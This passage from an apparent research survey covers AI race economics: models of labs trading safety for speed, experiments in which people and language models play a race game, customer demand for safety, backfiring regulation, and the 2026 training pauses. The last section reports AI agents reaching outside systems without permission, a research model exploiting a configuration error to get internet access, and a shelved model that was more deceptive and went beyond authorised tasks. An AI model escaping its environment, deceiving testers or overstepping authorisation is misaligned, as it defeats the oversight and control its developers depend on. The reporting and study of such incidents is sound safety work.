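This makes *k* depend on the assumed danger of the race. Gan also tries a full-speed risk of 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. Delay then removes less hazard, only 1.7% a month at racing speed, so labs need less of a reason to race. The fitted *k* drops to about 0.01, and a lab that arrives a year late still has a 31% chance of the prize. The common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 4%. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%,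 no value of *k* fits, because discounting and indifference to others' losses alone would push labs past the assumed speed.

A lab's estimate of the risk therefore strongly affects how much it expects to lose by slowing down. Suppose the contest is as decisive as in the main scenario, with a *k* of 0.075, but the full-speed risk is only 25%. Arriving a year late then reduces the lab's expected payoff by 23% instead of 6%.

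The results also change sharply with *k*. If *k* were half as large, racing labs would spend 8% of their compute on research and the risk would be 49%. If it were twice as large, they would spend 95% on research, which is everything except the fixed safety share, and the risk would be 81%.

### One lab against a common rule

Gan also lets the rivals choose a best response to one lab's restraint. The table compares this case with a rule that holds every lab to the same research share.

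| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In the last row, the restrained lab almost stops. Its rivals slow down a little, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is a large drop for one company to cause, but only 27% of the drop under the common rule. By the same formulas, the lab's chance of the prize falls to about 1% and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's expected payoff more than doubles. Under the common rule, every lab's payoff would more than triple, but no lab would keep to the required speed voluntarily, because each would gain by speeding up again.

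When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up. If one of three labs drops back, the other two are closer to a two-way contest, in which a little extra speed changes the odds more. But each also expects to own more, so it has more to lose in a disaster. With *N* labs near the equilibrium, the second effect is stronger and rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times a lab's business. For three labs, the threshold is three times the business, exactly what the scenario assumes, so rivals hardly react to a small change. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up.

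More labs make the race faster. With two labs, each spends 11% of its compute on research and the risk is 53%. With four or five, those figures rise to 95% and 81%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found a similar effect when more firms shared a fixed pool of resources, whereas each new lab in Gan's model brings its own compute. For the figures above, Gan assumes that the number of labs doesn't affect the industry's total danger at a given speed. If each lab instead adds a fixed danger, the labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case that Gan calculates.

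Requiring more safety research lowers the risk, but labs respond by speeding up, which offsets part of the gain. If every lab has to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the risk falls to 53.6%. It would fall to about 46% if the labs kept their research share at 50%, but they raise it to 75% because safer research makes speed less risky. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. Gan therefore expects little from the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which calls for audits but sets no limit on speed.

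If every lab published its research immediately, no lab could get ahead, and this would work as well as a common rule. One lab's research would then change every lab's arrival date and danger in the same proportion, so the best choice for that lab would also be the best for the industry. A lab that cut its research by a tenth would delay all three labs by about six days without falling behind. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, so they still have a reason to race. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can also read what the labs publish.

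### How long a leader can slow down

In the models so far, all the labs start at the same level. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) instead models a leader and a follower. They are countries in the paper, but the same arithmetic works for labs. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month, so progress from copying slows as the gap shrinks.

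Suppose that the leader is 30 units ahead and both advance at 5 units a month, which makes the lead six months. The follower gets 1 unit a month from its own research and 4 from copying. If the leader stops, the follower doesn't catch up in six months, because it has less and less to copy. With *a* for the follower's own speed, *G* for the gap and *δ* for the fraction that copying closes each month, it takes

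ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

months. Here *δ* is 4/30 and the answer is about twelve.

A leader that slows down without stopping loses much less. If it advances at 4.5 units a month, a tenth slower than before, the gap shrinks to about 26 units and stays there, because the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows. The lead falls from six months to 5.8. At half its original speed, the leader would be 4.5 months ahead. The follower overtakes only if the leader moves more slowly than the follower's own research, which is 1 unit a month in this example. In Gan's full calibration, a leader could cut research to about 0.9% of its compute without being overtaken. At 0.5%, it would lose the lead after about 20 months.

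This helps a restrained lab whose rivals depend on its ideas, but the size of the effect is an assumption. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's guesses of a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up, which imply that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from copying. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. A pause also becomes riskier the longer it lasts. Even if both sides have paused and the gap stays the same, the follower's compute keeps growing, so after two years it could secretly restart and catch up in 5.7 months.

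Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers how a leading lab could use a one-year lead. Since compute quadruples in a year, a lab that starts a year late can follow its original full-speed path with one eighth of its compute instead of half. It could spend the first year entirely on safety research and then put most of its compute into safety during development. In the scenario, this strategy reduces the risk from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the services they would have received over five years, but they lose all of the services from the first two years, which a lab that depends on its revenue could hardly survive.

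### Taking the compute from customers

A lab can avoid falling behind at all if it takes the extra safety compute from its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources of compute for a single regulated lab. If customers' share falls from 45% to 35% and safety's rises from 5% to 15%, the risk drops from 75% to 58% and no model arrives late. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have had during the takeoff. Doing more of the safety work early lowers the risk to 51% for the same loss of services, because safety knowledge gained early protects all later development and the services customers lose early come from weaker models.

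In the three-lab race, one lab that moved this much compute from customers to safety would lower the total risk from 75% to about 70% and keep its one-third chance of the prize. These figures again come from combining Gan's formulas and aren't a published result. The lab would also lose sales, which the race model doesn't include.

Taking compute for safety work from research can still hurt customers less than taking it from them directly. Cutting research delays better models and the day when the lab finishes its research and can give that compute to customers. If customers could then use more than about 64% of all compute, the delay hurts them enough that they are better off giving up some compute now. Below that share, part of the compute for safety should come from research. The case for cutting research is also stronger when safety work needs more compute, because each further unit taken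 from customers hurts them more than the last.

Whether compute for extra safety work should come from research or from serving customers depends heavily on how much of the lab's compute already goes to research. If that share is more than 64%, each percentage point taken from research causes so little delay that the safety compute should come from research, however much compute customers can use. Reported shares fall both above and below 64%.

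| Lab and period | Reported share of compute spending |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% on research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% on research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% on research and development; at least 62% on everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 73% on everything except paying customers |

The "at least" figures come from Anthropic's prospectus and include free users and internal use, so its research share could be lower. The others are estimates by the research group Epoch AI. For OpenAI in 2025, Gan cites Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which covers five developers. Most of these figures measure dollars, and some include safety work.

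Gan's assumption of 50% for research seems reasonable for OpenAI and perhaps low for Anthropic. The assumed 5% for safety is about right for Anthropic. If safety takes 6% of research compute, as it did in the one week that Anthropic measured, and research takes 60–73% of the total, safety gets about 4% of all compute. OpenAI promised far more in 2023, when it pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years.

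Using Anthropic's 2026 accounts, Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. That advice is for a regulator who cares about risk and customers, and who takes rivals into account only by limiting delay to twelve months. A lab deciding for itself would also weigh its chance of winning the prize, which falls if it cuts research, against the revenue it loses if it takes the compute from customers.

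## Experiments: how people and language models play the race

The models discussed so far mostly assume that each lab works out its best response. Researchers have also had people and language models play a simplified AI race to see what they do. The game's rules come from a model in which labs tend to copy whoever is doing well, without calculating at all.

### Copying the winners

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a hundred labs that race each other in pairs. In every round, a lab plays either safe or unsafe. Safe play costs *c* and moves the lab forward at speed 1, while unsafe play costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed, *s*. The two labs split a benefit *b* from their products each round, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish the race takes a prize. A lab that always plays unsafe loses everything with probability *p*, and one that plays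 unsafe half the time bears half that risk.

With *c* at 1, *b* at 4 and *s* at 1.5, a lab earns the following in each round.

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Lab plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Playing unsafe earns a lab more whatever its rival does, so the only selfish reason to play safe is the risk of losing everything later. Han and colleagues compare labs that are always safe, labs that are never safe, and conditionally safe labs, which start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Occasionally, a lab compares its earnings with another lab's and may switch to that lab's strategy, most often when the other lab earns more.

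In a short race, the prize outweighs everything earned along the way. Two safe labs each expect half of it. Two unsafe labs also expect half each and get it *s* times as fast, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. Measured by earnings per round, labs do better if all of them are safe when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safe play needs a higher risk than this to spread. A safe lab gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe lab gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much in total, and gets it *s* times as fast. Safe play therefore tends to spread only if

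*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe labs are one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe play takes over even though every lab would earn more if all were safe, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation in this range. Below 33%, they would let labs take the risk. They count only the labs' own earnings and treat finishing sooner as a benefit in itself. If only the size of the prize mattered, two safe labs would do better than two unsafe ones at any risk above zero.

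The upper threshold rises from 78% with two labs to 94% with five, because a single unsafe lab can take the prize from all the others. If all labs share the risk, the thresholds for short races hardly change, since a safe lab that is losing to an unsafe one already expects to gain little.

In a long race, the payoffs in the table matter more than the prize. Without monitoring, two labs do better if both play unsafe, unless *p* is above 50%. According to Han and colleagues, conditionally safe play starts to spread at 25%, so between those values labs may be too cautious and regulators might have to encourage risk-taking. But their formula leaves out the risk a conditionally safe lab takes when it copies an unsafe rival. With that risk included, conditionally safe play would spread only above 50%, and the excess caution would disappear. Monitoring can still make labs too cautious in their model,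 because a lab caught playing unsafe earns nothing in that round.

Real companies differ in how many rivals they have and how many others look to them as an example. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, therefore put the labs on networks. When every lab had the same number of neighbours, little changed. When a few labs had very many neighbours and most had few, unsafe play became much rarer in both short and long races. They suggest that regulators could then influence all the labs by targeting a few. This may not help much at the frontier, where a handful of companies all compete with one another.

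### What a careful player earns

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this model into a two-player game. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against an anonymous competitor and could see both sides' past moves, progress and accumulated risk.

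Safe play advances a player by 1 step and unsafe play by 1.5, and the payoffs in each round are those in the table above. From the fifth round on, there is a 20% chance after each round that the race ends, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player with more steps then gets 100 units, or each player gets 50 if they tie. A winner who has always played unsafe has a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all earnings from the race, depending on the version of the game. The risk is proportionally lower for a winner who played unsafe in only some rounds, and the loser faces no risk.

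The table shows expected earnings for players who never change their behaviour. A player who always plays safe against a rival who never does earns 0.6 units in each of nine rounds, or 5.4 units in total. The rival's expected earnings are 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 units, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Always safe, rival never safe | Never safe, rival always safe | Both never safe |
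|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

If these were the only two strategies and the maximum risk were below about 51%, the only Nash equilibrium would have both players unsafe. Between 51% and 92%, there would be two equilibria, one with both players safe and one with both unsafe.

Always playing safe stops being an equilibrium once players can mix safe and unsafe moves. A player who is unsafe in one round and safe in the rest beats an always-safe rival by half a step. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, one unsafe move in a nine-round race carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so this player expects about 99 units instead of 59.

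Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, players start unsafe and stay unsafe in every equilibrium. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both to start safe and copy each other. A player who starts safe and then copies an unsafe rival stays half a step behind for the whole race and earns 16.6 units in nine rounds. Playing unsafe from the start would earn only 6.8, because the player would then share first place and its risk.

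At a maximum risk of 10%, a player who takes the same half step, playing safe only in the first round, finishes less than 4% behind but earns 16.6 units instead of 61.2. Luck plays no part in who wins this game, so a player can lose the whole prize by giving up even less speed than the restrained lab's tenth.

### What people did

People responded much less to the risk than these equilibria suggest. From the second round on, they played unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to compare 60% with 90% and found no difference. They added the 10% version later. It differs from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, which is small to moderate, and the difference is no longer statistically significant after controlling for other player characteristics. They also ran the versions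 one after another, and the share of South African participants ranged from 23% in one to 69% in another, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The rival's last move predicted how a player would act, but the player's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, did not. If the rival had just played unsafe, the odds that the player would do the same were about 2.3 times as high, enough to raise a 45% chance to 65%.

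The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had been safe in the previous round, being one step further behind was associated with about a third higher odds of unsafe play, equivalent to a rise from a 50% chance to 57%. This result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After their own unsafe move, players who are further ahead are instead slightly more likely to play unsafe again. Averaged over all situations, a player's position has no clear effect. Position is also hard to separate from habit, since playing unsafe often tends to put people ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they had not planned these analyses and that the results are not estimates of cause and effect.

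Older experiments on patent races studied effort rather than safety. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model of a multi-stage race, which predicts that players try hardest when they are close and that a follower eases off as the gap grows. Level players invested more near the end, but people tended to invest more as they progressed anyway. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not come close to a monopoly as the gap widened. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

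A newer experiment came closer to the theory. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) found that players invested most when they were level, less when they were ahead and least when they were behind. Those who started behind also won less often. Together, these experiments give a leading lab little reason to expect a slightly slower rival to give up, as it does in the models where a day's head start is enough to make the rival quit. The results are more encouraging for a lab that has fallen a little behind, because the leader may not pull away as fast as the theory predicts.

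### What language models did

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Most were small versions built for speed and low cost. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

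The next table shows how often players were unsafe at each maximum risk. The first row is Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of the prediction from Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, in which players usually copy more successful strategies. The figures for people exclude the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
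| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

None of the players in this table came near the predicted collapse of unsafe play at 90% risk. Claude Opus 5 responded much more sharply to risk than they did. It played unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, and its average of 33% unsafe play implies that it was mostly safe at 60% risk too. For two identical players, this is close to the best joint result, because two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones only if the maximum risk is below about 13%, but the model's choices don't show that it had worked this out.

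Each language model's play varied less than people's did. Pham and colleagues sorted play in the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's games followed just three. The best predictor of a player's next choice was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about as often as people did, but they were only weakly related to its rival's last move.

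Instructions in the prompt could outweigh all of this. Describing a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a lab used language models to predict how its rivals would react, the predictions might therefore mostly reflect the assumptions it had written into the prompt.

The models may not have understood the game either. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time but could update the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculate expected earnings only 17% of the time. When they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected Qwen's choices if P meant safe, but not if Q did. Larger models may do better, but sensible-looking moves are not enough to show that they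 do.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with more players, but only with the two small GPT models.

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, although in Han and colleagues' model it spreads more easily in larger groups. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe far more often in these group games than in the two-player game, but Pham and colleagues did not run a matching two-player version, so the cause could be the prompt or the payoffs. The payoffs change a lot with group size. If everyone plays safe, each player earns 0.33 units a round in a group of three, earns nothing in a group of four, and loses 0.2 units in a group of five.

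When the prompt didn't describe the executive, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% of the time when it was last. This fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt described a moderately or strongly risk-seeking executive, the model played unsafe more often when leading or tied than when last, perhaps because the players in the lead had got there by playing unsafe more often.

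### From players to labs

Players in the human experiment received £2 for taking part and could win a £2 prize. A player who was always safe against a rival who never was earned about £1.07 less than in a race where both were safe. People may ignore the difference between a 60% and a 90% risk when so little depends on it, or they may just enjoy winning. A lab has far more at stake and can pay people to study the decision, so the players' lack of response to risk is weak evidence that labs would ignore danger. However, labs can't know their exact risk, which the players could read on the screen.

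The risk in the game also falls only on winners, so a player facing a 90% risk can do well by deliberately staying half a step behind. A lab couldn't protect itself this way from a disaster that would hit every lab. The experiment also can't show whether people would be more careful if their unsafe play could hurt others, and harm to others is the main concern about AI labs.

Playing safe is especially disadvantageous when the player with more steps always wins. If each player's chance of the prize were instead proportional to its steps, as in a memoryless patent race, an always-safe player would win 40% of the time against a never-safe one and earn an average of 45.4 units instead of 5.4. At a maximum risk of 60%, the never-safe rival would average only 37.8. Always playing safe would earn more than never playing safe, whether the rival was always safe or never safe. Nobody has yet run this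 version, so it isn't known whether people would become more careful if a small lead mattered less.

The players were 28 years old on average, and 44% were from South Africa. They decided alone, within two minutes, and played a single race. Lab executives, by contrast, answer to boards and investors, talk to their competitors and expect to meet them again. The finding that people match their rival's moves is the most likely to carry over to labs, because researchers have found the same habit in many other repeated games. It suggests that one lab's restraint or corner-cutting could spread to others. But players saw their rival's move immediately after each round, while labs know much less about one another's safety work.

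## When customers pay for safety

In the race experiments, playing safe lowered a player's payoff in every round, and nobody compensated the player. A real lab sells its models, and some buyers will pay more for a safer one. If they pay enough, the higher price covers the lab's safety spending. How much of the safety tax the lab recovers depends on who would otherwise bear the harm and how much of the buyers' savings the lab can charge for.

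### What a safer model is worth to its buyers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a lab that sells several competing firms access to a language model. The firms build products on it, and its mistakes cost them money through fines or a damaged reputation. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots may give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The lab isn't liable for these mistakes and its own reputation doesn't suffer, so it invests in safety only because the firms will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

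Suppose that ten agencies each lose 10 a month to such mistakes, and that safety training would halve their losses, saving them 50 in total. If the lab and the agencies have equal bargaining power, the lab gets half of this, 25, in higher fees. It therefore profits from training that costs 20 a month. If the training costs 30, the lab loses 5, even though it and the agencies together would gain 20. The agencies would be better off covering the lab's loss, but each negotiates its own fee, and only after the lab has decided how much training to do.

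In the full model, the firms can also train the model further on their own data. Write *n* for the amount of safety data the lab uses, counting the model's initial safety as 1, and *k* for the amount a firm adds. The lab's data is less relevant to any one firm, so it does only as much good as *n*^*ρ* of the firm's own data, where *ρ* is between 0 and 1. The firm's losses from accidents are

*L* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*,

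where *L* is what it would lose with no extra safety work and *β* measures how quickly data reduces accidents. If a unit of data costs the firm *c*, it adds data until the combined safety level, *k* + *n*^*ρ*, reaches

(*βL*/*c*)^(1/(1 + *β*)).

If the lab has already gone that far, the firm adds nothing.

The lab has *N* customers, gets a share *φ* of whatever it saves them, and pays *C* for a unit of data. As long as the firms are adding data of their own, more safety work by the lab only saves them that expense. The lab then chooses

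*n* = (*Nφρc*/*C*)^(1/(1 − *ρ*)).

Once the firms add nothing, more work by the lab does prevent accidents, and it chooses

*n* = (*NφρβL*/*C*)^(1/(1 + *ρβ*)).

The lab's actual choice is the smaller of the two, but never less than 1. Both formulas assume that customers pay a flat subscription.

The table gives an example in which *L* is 100, both kinds of data cost 1 per unit, *β* is 1, and *φ* and *ρ* are ½. In this example, each firm has the same amount at stake no matter how many customers the lab has, for instance because new customers work in other industries.

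| Customers | Lab's safety data | Each firm's own data | Combined safety level | Each firm's accident losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 184 | 0 | 13.6 | 7.4 |

A lab with more customers spends more on safety because the same training helps all of them. With up to forty customers, though, the extra spending doesn't prevent any accidents, because each customer cuts its own safety work enough to offset it.

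Competition among the customers makes them want more safety than would maximise their joint profits. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, which also makes firms willing to pay more for a safer model. By Tsoy's formulas, with *β* at 1, ten firms whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical each aim for a safety level twice as high as the level that would be best for them jointly. But competition also lowers profits, and a firm with less business has less to lose from accidents. If the same ten firms sold unrelated products, each would aim for a safety level about 60% higher than it does when they compete.

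Rivals reduce the fees a lab can charge, but Tsoy argues that they don't reduce the reward for extra safety. Suppose an agency would gain 50 from the lab's model and nothing from going without AI. With equal bargaining power, it pays the lab 25 above the cost of running the model. If it could instead gain 40 from a rival's model supplied at cost, it pays the lab only 5 above that cost. Safety training that saves the agency another 5 raises the fee by 2.5 in both cases. This result requires some obstacle to switching, because otherwise price competition would leave the labs with no profit.

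Moving existing liability from the firms to the lab changes nothing in this model except the fees, which rise to cover it. New liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the harm. If it can't, the liability mainly makes the business less profitable, and safety spending may fall.

Even partial repayment by customers helps a lab that pays for compute out of revenue. With a permanent safety tax of 0.10 and a loop gain of 0.9, the lab would end up with 37% of its rivals' research compute. If higher fees returned 60% of the tax and the lab spent that money on research, it would end up with 67%. This may be optimistic, because Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful and that safety costs the lab only money, not delays or refused sales.

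### Harms that buyers don't pay for

Customers will pay to avoid their own losses, such as errors, leaked data and lawsuits. They have much less reason to pay for preventing harm to outsiders, unless courts or regulators make them bear the cost. Tsoy's model covers only fairly small, frequent errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks.

Suppose that a disaster would cost each of a lab's 1,000 customers 1,000, and that safety work costing 300 would make it 0.1 percentage points less likely. Each customer's expected loss falls by 1, so together they gain 1,000. But a customer who moves to a cheaper rival gets the same protection, as long as the lab still does the work. No customer has a selfish reason to pay extra for it, so the lab bears the whole cost. If the same work prevented errors that would cost each customer 1, only those who bought the safer model would benefit. With equal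 bargaining power, the lab could charge them half of the 1,000 they gain and make a profit.

A safer product can increase the total harm to outsiders because firms use it more. If accidents fall from 2 to 1.8 per thousand uses but use grows by a fifth, total accidents rise by 8%. Tsoy finds that, for this reason, counting harm to consumers doesn't always increase the best level of safety spending, though it does when training can prevent most of the harm.

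### How a weak standard can backfire

A government might respond by requiring firms that sell AI products to meet a minimum safety standard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that this can make the products less safe. In the paper's model, a generalist, such as a frontier lab, first builds an AI model with some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it to a particular use and may make it safer. Safer products earn more revenue, and the two companies agree in advance how to split it.

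In the paper's main example, the final product earns revenue equal to its safety level. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost. The table shows the outcomes if the companies split the revenue equally. The unregulated case and the last row come from the paper, and the other two rows are calculated from the same formulas.

| Minimum standard | Safety from generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
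|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a standard of 0.40, the generalist can stop investing in safety. The specialist then has to reach 0.40 on its own, and does so because it still makes a small profit. The generalist loses some revenue but saves all of its safety costs. In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to the legal minimum, while one below 0.375 has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives both companies a share, some standard just below the unregulated level lowers safety.

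Standards for both companies can make the product safer and let both earn more, as in the last row. A promise alone can't achieve this, because if the generalist invested 0.50, a specialist free to choose would stop at 0.75. The specialist would then earn 0.31 and the generalist only 0.125, less than it would earn with no agreement. The standard for the specialist prevents this, so companies in this position have a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

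Safety standards don't backfire in Tsoy's model. A standard below the level that firms would choose anyway has no effect, and a higher one never makes the lab invest less. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. Laufer and colleagues' generalist agrees its share of the revenue before deciding how much to spend on safety, so it can leave the work to the specialist. Tsoy's lab negotiates after making its safety investment, and customers who have to fix an unsafe model will pay less for it. Labs that release a model and then sell access to it are closer to Tsoy's case, while a long-term revenue-sharing deal is closer to Laufer and colleagues'.

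### Whether buyers choose safety

Both models assume that buyers notice and value safety. There seems to be little direct evidence that they do, and most of it concerns privacy, trust or politics rather than accidents.

The most careful study is *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* by Zou (2026), who works at a company called Profound. In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Each made six choices between two hypothetical plans that differed in price and data handling, and could also choose neither. The answers imply that people would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, but only $2.97 to keep the conversations out of training data. For highly sensitive tasks, the first figure rose to $15.24. Price was the main reason for 38% of the choices, more than any other factor.

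These choices were hypothetical, and people's actual behaviour suggests weaker demand. More than 80% of respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they wrote. All the features protect the user, so the results don't measure what people would pay to protect anyone else.

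Greater trust doesn't necessarily lead to more sales either. Among the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher. Yet Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of all users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. Among people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it in their top three for trust, compared with 76% of its users. Using Claude may lead people to trust it, or people who trust it may be more likely to choose it. If trust comes mainly from use, a careful lab will find it hard to win new customers through its reputation for being careful.

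Customers did react quickly to a political dispute in early 2026. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the app-data company Sensor Tower. On 28 February, as OpenAI announced its deal with the department, almost four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT as the day before. Anthropic had declined a similar partnership, and Claude's US downloads rose by 37% and then 51% on consecutive days. On 2 March, they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time.

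The effect on use was much smaller. ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily US users than a week earlier, and its worldwide mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's. The data cover only a few days and have no comparison group, and Anthropic had recently made it easier for new Claude users to import their history from other assistants. The data do suggest that a public stand can win a lab some customers, at least for a while, but people were objecting to a military contract, so this isn't evidence that they would leave a lab for skimping on safety tests.

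Businesses have more to lose from a faulty model, but surveys differ on what they want. Willison (2024) quotes a 2024 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures in which 46% of organisations cited security and safety as a reason for moving to a new model, while 44% cited price and 42% performance. The question combined safety with security, and Menlo invests in Anthropic. The software company Dataiku reports that 55% of chief information officers have switched models at least once, mainly to cut costs. A 2026 survey of large companies by the investment firm a16z links much of Anthropic's growth to coding and to better writing and reasoning. eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* reports that 65% of that survey's respondents preferred to buy from existing suppliers when they could, partly out of trust.

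Some buyers have noticed safer behaviour. VentureBeat reports that the software company GitLab found Claude unusually good at avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors". But many companies can't test for this themselves. In a survey reported by Fortune (2026), a third of business buyers said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools. If only half of the ten travel agencies could tell that the lab's model had become safer, the lab would collect 12.5 in higher fees for training that cost 20.

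## The pauses of 2026: what restraint cost the labs that tried it

Much of the restraint that AI labs showed in 2026 followed incidents in which AI agents got into outside computer systems without permission during training or testing. Customers had little to do with it. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training, and OpenAI shelved an AI model it had planned to sell. These decisions are the closest thing to a real test of the race models, but most of them lasted only weeks, and the labs did not estimate lost sales in their own accounts.

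### What the labs held back

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI had also stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then checked these runs one by one, and a significant number were still on hold on 18 August. Smaller training runs continued, so Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a pause in "some aspects" of training. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

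Over the same weeks, OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra, a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of its cyber capabilities. OpenAI announced the delay on 7 August and launched Astra within five weeks.

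OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed reinforcement learning and its internal use of frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

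OpenAI also gave up a release it had planned for October, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks testers had authorised. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave it as an example of a model the company was holding back.

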